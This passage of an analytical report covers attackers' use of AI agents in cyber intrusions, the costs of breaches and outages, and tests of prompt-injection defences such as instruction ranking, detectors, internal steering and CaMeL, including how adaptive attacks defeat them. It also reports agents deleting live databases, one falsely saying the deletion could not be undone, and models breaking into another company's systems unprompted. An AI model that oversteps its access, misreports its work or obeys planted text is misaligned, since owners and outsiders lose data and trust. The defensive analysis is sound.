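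Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in the same CyberScoop article. He said Anthropic had shared the technical traces privately with companies and research labs. He agreed that the operation wasn't fully automatic, and said people had done the hardest part, which was building the software around Claude. But he estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have taken a team of about ten.

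Klein's reply makes the estimate easier to interpret but doesn't let anyone check it. The 80% to 90% applies to work done after the software was built. Attackers can build such software once and use it against many targets, so the human labour per target falls with each new target. If they can download it, they avoid most of the work of building it. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described several operations that used freely available attack software or versions of it.

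Anthropic corrected its announcement the day after publishing it. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. It changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is far slower but still faster than a person could work.

### An unskilled attacker in 55 countries

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money, who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators learned about the campaign from the attacker's own files, which were on an unprotected server.

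There were fewer than 600 victims because some organisations owned several of the devices. In multiple organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of staff login credentials.

AI models from at least two companies planned the attacks and wrote most of the tools, and the attacker then ran them. This was closer to a person with an expert adviser than to an agent acting by itself. It worked badly whenever conditions differed from the plan, because the attacker couldn't repair a failed tool or think of another approach. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems, after which the attacker moved on to easier targets. AWS concluded that AI had given the attacker efficiency and scale, but not much depth of skill.

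An agent that reads its own error messages and tries again could provide some of the persistence this attacker lacked. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes a later case in which criminals told Claude to keep trying other approaches until one succeeded.

The attacker also tried to get into victims' backup systems, which AWS considered possible preparation for ransomware. AWS doesn't report that ransomware followed. If the attacker had used it, the victims would have lost the use of their machines as well as control of their credentials.

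### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's next major report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cyberattackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The table lists five of the operators.

| Operator | Organisations targeted | Breaches described |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email from at least 8 organisations, and several other thefts |
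| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | No total | Several companies, plus the customers of two software providers |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | An education company, a retailer and a government agency |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | About 30 AI companies in one four-day campaign, and others earlier | At least two, with 26 gigabytes taken from one |
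| French-speaking activist | 42 | At least 14 |

Some press coverage made the Russian group's targets sound more uniform than they were. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) described more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic's count also includes think tanks and companies, as well as organisations that the group had only scouted or planned to attack. But Anthropic reports that the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so "more than 20" may be too low.

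In the confirmed thefts, the group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government authority. Most of the people in those records probably had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine, the group's main interest.

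The group used Claude for advice and also in automated workflows that set up its servers, sent deceptive emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if so. The operators mostly intervened to improve the workflows, but Anthropic also writes that a person made each targeting decision. It doesn't give start or end dates for the operation.

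The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates wanted money. They broke into a company that provides software online and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the cloud accounts of over 40 corporate customers. The token theft took about 34 hours, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the rest took. It says that agents did nearly all of the work, while the operators set broad goals and often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from.

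Without the agents, the operators might have needed more people or more time, but the breach reached so many victims because the software company sat between its customers and their data. The Drift thieves may have affected more organisations than this breach did, apparently without using a model. Another attacker in the September report took data from thousands of customers of a second software company, using Claude to help build tools and understand the systems. Anthropic treats autonomy and harm separately, and notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

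In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, running the campaign for a month on stolen access to AI models. The activist did not demand a ransom, but stole data that included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and applications from students, some of them children.

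The activist used Claude to build a search service that combined this material with tens of millions of records from older leaks, then published the service on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

Anthropic disrupted all five operations and says it shared what it learned with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The Russian-speaking extortionist failed to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, which was one of his main aims.

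### Intrusions without an operator

In most of these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. By autumn 2026, some attackers were leaving more of this work to software.

In a campaign that began on 25 September, a hacker used agents to try to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the agents breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins, and that the hacker had nothing more to do after starting them. Satter (2026), in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, the Reuters report that revealed the case, makes the slightly weaker claim that the hacker "did almost none of the work".

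In November, Google described what its analysts believe is the first intrusion with no person involved at any stage. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that a system of several agents examined updates to widely used software, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked websites that still had those flaws. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education sites, but Otto does not say how many victims there were.

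People had still built that system and given it access to models, so "no person" applies only to the intrusion. The attackers' speed also left conspicuous traces, which make such an attack easier to notice. Even so, only a year earlier Anthropic had considered unreliable results an obstacle to full autonomy, and these attackers had apparently overcome it well enough to get in.

During testing in July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, with no malicious person directing them (Wilkinolls, 2026).

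### Whether cheaper attacks create more victims

Anthropic argues that agents reduce the labour and skill an attack requires but leave the potential payoff largely unchanged. Organisations once too small or too poor to be worth attacking would then become profitable targets. Shao draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's report and adds that swindlers can be less selective about their victims.

The argument can be written as a simple condition. Let c be the cost of one attempt, s the chance that it succeeds, V what the attacker earns from a success and m the cost of turning a success into money, for example by finding a buyer for the data. An attack pays on average if:

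V > c / s + m

The autumn campaign provides real figures for c and s. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or roughly $4 for each of 1,200 sites. About 8% of the attempts succeeded, so each breach cost about $50. Suppose a hypothetical human specialist charged $500 per site and succeeded equally often. Each breach would cost about $6,000. If m were zero, a company whose data would sell for $1,000 would be worth attacking with agents but not with the specialist.

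The $50 covers only the use of models, not the hacker's own time, other equipment or anything in m. If selling the data from each breach took $300 worth of work, the attacker would need to earn more than $350 from it, and free attempts would lower that only to $300. At this price, making attempts cheaper matters much less than reducing the labour after a breach. Agents may reduce that labour too, since Claude set the demands and wrote the notes in the August 2025 extortion case. But somebody still has to collect the money, and stolen data may fetch less if many thieves sell it at the same time.

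Comparing agents with manual work also overstates their advantage, because criminals have used automatic tools to search for weak systems for years. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked in the CyberScoop article whether greater speed and scale would be enough to make hackers choose language models over other automation, given the models' limitations. Older tools can try common passwords on thousands of devices, but they can't easily navigate an unfamiliar company's network once inside. Agents probably have the greatest advantage after the break-in, which is when the ShinyHunters affiliates relied on them most.

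Good security lowers the success rate, s, which raises the cost of each breach, though perhaps not enough. At $4 an attempt, a success rate of 1% would still mean only about $400 per breach. In the Amazon case, the attacker abandoned well-protected systems for easier ones, which is a better reason for an owner to fix basic weaknesses. Fixing them protects that owner, but may shift some of the attacks to others.

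There is good evidence that attempts now take little effort, but less evidence that attackers choose victims they would once have ignored. Deere and Cummins are large companies that would have attracted thieves anyway, though they may not be typical, because reporters tend to name victims that readers recognise. To show a change, researchers would have to compare the sizes of all victims before and after agents became common.

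More attempts don't necessarily lead to proportionally more breaches. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used for websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

### How representative the cases are

Companies choose which attacks to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse, and Martin points out that Anthropic gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. Readers therefore cannot calculate from the report what share of users carry out attacks or how often attackers succeed.

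A separate Anthropic study examined 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The figure is a count, not a rate. One attacker may have several accounts, an account may never have been used in a successful attack, and the count depends on Anthropic's detection methods.

Success rates vary widely among the cases where both targets and breaches are known. The activist got into at least a third of 42 targeted organisations, while the autumn campaign breached about one site in twelve. The Chinese espionage group breached only a handful of its roughly 30 targets, though CyberScoop first reported that it had breached at least 30. Anyone adding up such cases has to check whether each number refers to targets or to victims.

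Anthropic also sees only the use of its own models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that attackers can use similarly capable models that are free to download, which may be harder to set up but cost less. Published cases probably underrepresent attackers who run such models privately, because no provider can observe them. The cases may also understate what an agent can do when no one stops it, because Anthropic stopped the operations it describes.

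TechRadar reported that some researchers suspected Anthropic of publicising the 2025 espionage case partly to make its model look powerful. Disclosure can also embarrass a company by generating headlines about criminals using its product. David Agranovich, who works on security at Anthropic's competitor Google, warned in a post quoted by Martin that companies will stop sharing such cases unless somebody rewards or requires disclosure.

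## What losses of machines, data and accounts cost

Few victims of these attacks have published what they lost, so comparing a hijacked agent with a wrecked computer means using figures for ordinary losses, such as missing laptops, leaked records and fraudulent payments. Those figures were not designed to measure the cost of a misused agent, and some leave out most of the cost of a disabled machine.

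### A lost laptop in 2009

In April 2009 the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, estimated that a lost business laptop cost its owner $49,246 on average. Ponemon interviewed 29 organisations about 138 missing laptops and added up seven kinds of cost, including replacement, investigation and lost productivity (ITBusiness.ca, *Average cost of a lost business laptop is $49,000*). The hardware cost between $913 and $2,500, according to *Hefty Price Tag for Lost Laptops*.

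The San Jose Mercury News' *Typical lost laptop costs companies nearly $50,000, study finds* (2009) attributes $39,297 of the average cost of a lost laptop, about 80%, to breached data and $5,871 to lost intellectual property. Together, these cost about 11 times as much as the other five kinds of cost, which totaled $4,078 and included the new computer.

The laptops in the study had gone missing, so a stranger might have been reading the files on them. An agent that wipes its own computer exposes no files. The closest figure for that loss is the $4,078, or somewhat less, because that figure includes legal and forensic work. A hijacker who copies the files and leaves the laptop running would cause the other $45,000 of loss.

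The cost of a lost laptop ranged from $1,213 to $975,527, and the most expensive case alone raised the average by almost $7,000. A laptop that its owner noticed was missing within a day cost $8,950 on average, compared with $115,849 for one that nobody noticed was missing for more than a week. Companies that notice a loss quickly can cancel passwords sooner, but they may also keep less data on their laptops.

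Intel, which had a commercial interest in laptop security, commissioned the study, as its *Notebook Computer Study Reveals Security Implications of Mobile Workforce* (2009) confirms. The costs were also estimates, and they did not apply well to other cases. *Lost Laptops Cost Billions* (Claburn, 2010) describes a follow-up in which 329 organisations had lost more than 86,000 laptops in a year, at a total cost of $2.1 billion. At the 2009 average, that many laptops would have cost about $4.3 billion, so Ponemon must have valued many of them at much less.

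The study is now mainly of historical interest. Encryption reduced the average loss by more than $20,000 in 2009, and many laptops now encrypt their disks by default, so a thief would probably get less data from a stolen one. Encryption does little against a hijacked agent, because the agent works while the owner is logged in and the files are readable.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with current laptops. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) has the nearest recent figure, an average of $4.07 million for breaches that began with physical theft or a physical security problem, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches. Each of those breaches exposed thousands of records, so the average is no guide to the cost of losing one laptop, let alone one with no data on it.

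### Company data breaches

The average breach costs $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026). Ponemon carried out the study, which covered 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which paid for the research and analysed it, sells security products.

These costs are also estimates. For the 2025 edition, Ponemon's researchers held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations and asked people to mark each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact amount. They excluded very small and very large breaches. The latest edition covers breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). IBM acknowledges that its sample is not scientific, has no calculable margin of error, and probably favours organisations with more mature security. The 12% rise since 2025 may therefore partly reflect which organisations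 took part.

The total cost of a breach also includes some of the cost of machines that stopped working. IBM counts downtime as "lost business", along with lost customers and damage to reputation. In 2025, lost business made up $1.38 million of the $4.44 million total. Even if all of that had been downtime, the other 69% would have come from costs such as investigation, notification, legal work and fines.

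Breaches are expensive partly because they are hard to notice. People notice a dead computer the next time they try to use it, but the organisations in the 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), breaches lasting more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, and shorter ones cost $4.32 million. Slower detection may not explain the whole difference, since complicated breaches probably both take longer to find and cost more to fix.

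The study measures what the organisation spends and loses, including credit monitoring for the people whose records leaked, but not what those people lose if a criminal uses the records. Customers may also pay more, because in 2025, 45% of the organisations said the breach had led them to raise their prices.

### Fraudulent payments and ransomware

A criminal who gets into a company's mailbox, or imitates one, can ask an employee or customer to send money to the wrong account. The FBI calls this business email compromise. A hijacker could do something similar with an agent that reads mail and pays invoices. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints of business email compromise and $3.05 billion in losses, or about $123,000 per complaint.

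Victims reported these losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and analysts adjusted some of them. The $123,000 average leaves out failed attempts and victims who never complained. Someone who loses $3 to a fake software licence is unlikely to file a report, so the typical fraud is probably smaller than the average.

The same report records only $32 million in losses from ransomware across 3,611 complaints, or about $9,000 per complaint. Total losses from email fraud appear to be 94 times as large. But the FBI's ransomware figure doesn't normally include lost business, time, wages, files or equipment, or the cost of hiring specialists to repair the damage, and some victims report no loss at all. The figure therefore omits most of the cost of having machines disabled, which this comparison needs.

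The FBI's data can't show whether ransomware or email fraud costs more. The two would have cost the same if each of the 3,611 ransomware victims had lost about $844,000. In 2025, IBM put the average cost of ransomware and extortion incidents that the attacker disclosed at $5.08 million. If every ransomware victim in the FBI's data had lost that much, the total would be $18.3 billion, six times the loss from email fraud. That total is almost certainly too high, because many of the FBI's complaints came from law firms, electricians and other businesses that are probably much smaller than the organisations IBM studied.

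Ransomware, too, can cause harm beyond the loss of a machine. IBM reports that attackers increasingly pressure victims by threatening their reputation or exposing employees' data and intellectual property.

The FBI received 3,963 complaints about data breaches at organisations, with an average loss of about $110,000. IBM's average is 45 times as large, but IBM studied breaches of at least a few thousand records and asked about indirect costs such as lost customers. The FBI counted what complainants reported, whatever the size of the breach. The FBI's average for breaches of personal data, about $19,500, is a more sensible starting point for someone who runs an agent at home.

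Victims can sometimes get stolen money back if they act quickly. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze 58% of the money. In one case, a city government in Oregon had sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account that the FBI already knew about from an earlier complaint, and the city's bank recalled the transfer.

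The 58% applies only to cases in which the team started this process, presumably because the money still seemed recoverable. The amount the team froze equals about 3% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

### How the statistics count AI

No dataset yet isolates losses from hijacked agents. Both the FBI and IBM now publish figures labelled "AI", but these cover other things.

The FBI labels any complaint that mentions AI as "AI Related". In 2025 the label covered 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up 71% of those losses, and the FBI's examples are mostly cloned voices, fake videos and machine-written messages. The label also covered 135 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $30 million, and 16 ransomware complaints with no reported loss. The FBI expects its count to be too low because victims who didn't realise that AI was involved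 would not have mentioned it. Some complaints could also describe hijacked agents, but there is no way to separate them from the total.

IBM counts attacks by people who used AI separately from attacks on AI systems. In its 2026 study, attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, and these breaches cost $6 million on average. Most involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, and the study does not identify the ones in which an agent carried out the attack. AI may not explain the extra million dollars, because many of the attacks hit banks and other financial companies, where the average breach costs $6.3 million anyway. Security Management mistakenly reported the $6 million as the average for all breaches.

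The second category, breaches that targeted an AI model or application, comes closer to hijacking. More than 20% of the organisations reported one, up from 13% a year earlier. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. These resemble stolen access more than prompt injection.

In 2025, IBM put the average cost of a breach involving an attack on an AI system at $4.46 million, almost exactly the average for all breaches, but did not give a separate cost for prompt injection. Seventeen percent of the organisations with such a breach reported prompt injection, which is only about 13 organisations in a sample of 600. For 2026, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* lists prompt injection among the costlier attacks on AI. Even a precise figure for prompt injection would combine agents that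 can send mail and make payments with chatbots that can only answer questions.

### Damage that agents did by accident

Accidents provide some direct evidence of what agents can damage, although few of the people affected have put a price on it.

In autumn 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude to find his desktop computer on the network and connect to it. After connecting, the agent also began updating the desktop's software and changed its startup settings, after which the desktop would not boot. The agent was running on a different computer, so it did this through its access to the desktop. Still, the loss was one disabled machine and some hours of repair, which is the kind of loss people expect from a careless agent.

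Fortune (2025) reported that the Replit agent deleted SaaStr's live database, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent also wrongly claimed the change could not be rolled back. Replit recovered the data, according to a press report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog. An owner could have believed the agent and given up on records that still existed.

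A similar accident in April 2026 did more harm to outsiders. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that a coding agent erased PocketOS's live database in about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

PocketOS also lost its recent backups because they were stored in the same place as the database. The newest copy that founder Jeremy Crane could find was three months old. He said publicly that three months of reservations and new customer sign-ups were gone, Information Age reported. The rental companies were left without their bookings, though they had not chosen the agent.

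The data was later restored. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explained that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. He also traced the accident to a token that gave access to the whole account when a narrower one would have been enough. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process didn't make clear which one to choose.

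A company can buy another computer, but it can recover lost business records only from a copy. No computer failed at SaaStr or PocketOS, and new ones would not have restored the records they lost. Each company was lucky that its hosting provider had a copy the agent could not delete.

These recoveries make accidental deletion look less serious, since the lasting loss was mostly time and customers' trust. A hijacker with the same access could also have copied the records.

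### When disabled machines cost billions

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 suggests that a disabled computer can be a large loss. The attackers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, tampered with an update to accounting software widely used in Ukraine. The malware spread from there through the networks of international companies. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files.

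The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its own loss at $250 million to $300 million and said it had reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. That comes to about $5,000 to $6,000 per machine. The hardware mostly survived, so the loss came largely from rebuilding the network and from the business Maersk couldn't do in the meantime.

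The second case was an accident, and nobody stole any data. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

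Dividing the $5.4 billion by Microsoft's count of affected computers gives about $635 per computer. The true average was probably higher, because Parametrix left out smaller companies and everyone outside the United States, but even several times that amount would be modest for one machine. The total was so large because so many computers failed at once.

The total cost of an event is the number of victims or machines multiplied by the average loss for each. At Maersk's higher figure, about 800 disabled computers cost as much as one breach at IBM's current average. NotPetya cost as much as 2,000 such breaches. An event that disables thousands of machines can therefore easily cost more than one that exposes a single company's records.

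Losses from data theft can grow in the same way as losses from a destructive program, because one thief can copy records from hundreds of companies. The Drift thefts may have affected about 700 organisations. If each had lost the average amount IBM reported, the total would have been $3.5 billion, though many of them probably lost far less.

The cost of replacing one machine is a poor guide to the cost of an outage, because the cost per machine can rise with the number disabled. A company can lend a spare laptop to one employee whose computer breaks, but if 45,000 computers break, it won't have enough spares and may have to stop work. That can also disrupt other companies that depend on it.

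Both disasters spread from software that customers trusted. The NotPetya attackers abused another company's update system, and CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update through its own. An agent with permission to publish updates could give a hijacker the same kind of access, as the attack on Cline showed on a much smaller scale. If the hijacker used it to disable customers' computers, those losses would count as harm through the agent's reach, not as machine damage. NotPetya and CrowdStrike are therefore strong evidence that disabled computers can be expensive, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that a hijacked agent can cost more than its own machine.

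Machine damage alone could become a disaster if it affected enough computers. Suppose the tampered Amazon Q extension had wiped a million computers, and each owner had lost the $600 from the earlier invented example. The total would have been $600 million, even if no owner had lost anything except the use of a computer. The company that publishes the agent could not reasonably regard this as a minor risk, even though each owner might.

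For one owner with one ordinary computer, the type of loss usually matters more, because a single fraudulent payment can cost more than all the computers in an office. The earlier break-even applies most directly to such an owner, but the figures do not include the probability that someone will hijack the agent.

### The losses compared

The amounts below come from different years and different methods, so they indicate rough size only.

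| Type of loss | Typical size | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laptop, hardware only | $913 to $2,500 in 2009 | Owner | Yes, by replacing it |
| One lost business laptop, including its data | $49,246 on average in 2009 | Employer, and people named in the data | The computer can be replaced, but disclosure can't be undone |
| Breach of an individual's personal data | About $19,500 per FBI complaint | The individual | Some money may be recoverable; disclosure can't be undone |
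| Breach of a company's data | $4.99 million on average in IBM's study; about $110,000 per FBI complaint | The company, its customers and people named in the records | Disclosure can't be undone |
| Business email fraud | About $123,000 per FBI complaint | Whoever sent the money | Sometimes, if a bank freezes the transfer quickly |
| Ransomware | About $9,000 per FBI complaint, without most downtime and repairs; $5.08 million in IBM's 2025 study when the attacker disclosed it | The victim organisation and its customers | Backups can restore files, but not secrecy |
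| Live database deleted by an agent | 30 hours of disruption at PocketOS; no published cost | The company and its customers | Yes, if a separate backup survives |
| Many computers disabled at once | $5.4 billion to more than $10 billion in the two largest cases here | Companies, their customers and the public | Most machines can be restored, but not the lost business |

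## Tests of defences against prompt injection

A defence against prompt injection can lower the probability of a hijacking or limit the damage from one. Developers lower the probability by training models to ignore planted text, marking the text so that models recognise it, or running a separate program to detect it. They limit the damage by restricting the software around the model, so that even a hijacked model can't do much harm.

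Success rates in tests of resistant models depend on the attacks that the testers thought of. A restriction in the software works regardless of how an attacker words the text, but only for the actions it covers, and it usually prevents some legitimate work too.

### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by their source. The company's own rules come first, then those of the business that built the application, then the user's requests, and last anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the acceptable responses as those that satisfy the highest-ranked instructions, narrowed further by each lower rank in turn. If a lower-ranked instruction would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores it.

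A model that follows this rule will not send project details to an outsider if the company's rules forbid it, even if an email contains a request for them. But planted text doesn't have to contradict other instructions. If a user wants a summary of an email, and the email contains a request to forward a file, the agent could do both. So developers also have to teach models that text from tools normally carries no authority. This is difficult because there are exceptions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be information in one context and an instruction in another. For example, a user who tells an agent to work through a colleague's emailed to-do list wants it to follow the instructions in the email.

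Guo and colleagues at OpenAI retrained the small model GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked messages. A second model kept revising the lower-ranked message to find one that made GPT-5-Mini disobey the higher-ranked one, and a short program graded each answer. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

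The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts as they went. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per assignment against the retrained one (about 52, compared with 33). When the model also checked its own answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. The assignments involved simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, and not mailboxes or bank accounts. On OpenAI's internal set of agent attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but that set was fixed, so the attacks were not adapted to the new training.

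### Marking and detection

Developers can put special markers around untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. David C writes that marking can make injection harder. He is warier of filters that search for known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

A detector is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. A strict detector also blocks ordinary emails and documents that the agent needs. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, measured this trade-off on 180 attack cases from AgentDojo, using gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Without a defence, attackers succeeded in 48.3% of cases. A detector called PIGuard reduced this to 1.1%, but the agent then completed only 58% of the ordinary tasks it had completed without a defence. Meta's PromptGuard-2 did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks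 the agent completed, but attackers still succeeded in 20.5% of cases. PromptGuard-2 barely helped once the attacker could rewrite the planted text over several rounds.

### Attackers who adapt

That last result fits a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which re-tested 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed with the defence in mind succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences were meant for jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers, and the rest dealt at least partly with prompt injection.

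Attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% against two marking methods, and from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. PIGuard did best among the detectors, with an attack success rate of 71%. More than 500 people also took part in a competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario. Automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected subset of the scenarios.

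These rates don't predict what an ordinary criminal would achieve, because the researchers assumed plenty of computing power and gave their automated search the detectors' confidence scores. Someone sending the same email to thousands of strangers wouldn't have those scores. The study does show that the original near-zero figures came from weak tests. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who wrote most of the planted text that researchers found on the public web in early 2026.

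### Training on more attacks

Training a model on more working attacks does not always make it better at resisting new ones. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in three new ways. The highest success rate was 47.5% against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

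The larger collection produced the more easily hijacked agent in three of four such comparisons, by eight cases, two cases and one case. The fourth comparison went the other way by one case. Each test used only 40 cases, and the researchers had picked cases that simple attacks could already break, as Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. These results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but they only weakly suggest that it makes an agent less safe.

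He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep rewording the few tricks that work. Their system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of tricks instead of new wording. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times per case then succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases.

Training can also make an agent less useful. One of the older methods cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 15%. The trained model's highest hijacking rate was also 15%, but an agent that finishes so little work is probably harder to misuse. With PIPETTE, the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed rose slightly, from 62% to 65%.

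### Steering the model from inside

Russinovich's own defence, from September 2026, changes the long lists of numbers that a model uses internally to represent the text it reads. Russinovich compared pairs of cases that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, and averaged the differences to find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to treating text as an instruction. He then checked that moving the numbers against this direction made the model follow embedded instructions less and, where he could test it, that moving them along it made the model follow them more. The software subtracts this direction from the numbers for all text that a tool returns, without judging which text is suspicious, so an attacker has no detector to fool.

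The defence cut hijacking rates on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five downloadable models, while the agents kept at least 93% of their ordinary performance. An adaptive attacker's success rate against the two main models fell from about 70% to 18–19%. None of the 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier competition worked, but only 128 of them had worked on the undefended model.

Steering was much weaker when the attacker kept the user's intended action but changed a detail. In a separate search for wording that would get past the defence, Russinovich succeeded in 13 of 18 such cases, compared with 3 of 18 where the attacker wanted a different action. If an agent pays invoices, changing one account number is enough to lose the money. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a commercial model can't add it.

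### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, assumes that a model may obey planted text. It uses two models, as Willison had proposed earlier. The planning model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter connects the two.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, an example from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In a design like CaMeL, the agent would proceed as follows:

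1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries and emails the result to the boss.
2. The interpreter starts the program and reads the calendar. One entry is an invitation from a stranger, with a line asking for a copy of the schedule. The interpreter labels the calendar text with its source and with who may see it.
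3. The quarantined model formats the text. It may obey the stranger's line, but all it can do is return text.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. The boss's address came from the user, and the policy allows the boss to see the calendar, so the email goes out.

The stranger can't add a recipient or an action, because the planning model finished the program before the system read the calendar. But the stranger can still alter the schedule, so the boss might turn up for a meeting that doesn't exist. Labels matter more when the program has to take the recipient's address from an untrusted email. The policy can then block the message, or the interpreter can ask the user whether to send it.

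CaMeL therefore gives two kinds of protection of unequal strength. Separating the models fixes which actions can run and in what order. The labels restrict which data can go into those actions, but they are only as good as the policy and the tracking. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals indirectly, through the steps it skips. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete.

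Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that the software enforces its policy. Their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Despite the proof, an attack can still succeed if the policy allows the harmful action.

### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues reported that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that in many of the runs where CaMeL resisted an attack, it also left the user's task unfinished. For example, the user might receive a raw list of emails instead of an answer to the question. This is another reason for caution about CaMeL's low attack rates.

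The defence hampers an agent more when it operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for pages it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for events such as a cookie notice appearing. These plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. A misleading page could also make the quarantined model report something false and so send the program down a branch that suited the attacker. Foerster and colleagues left out the policy checks, which are hard to write for an action as general as a mouse click.

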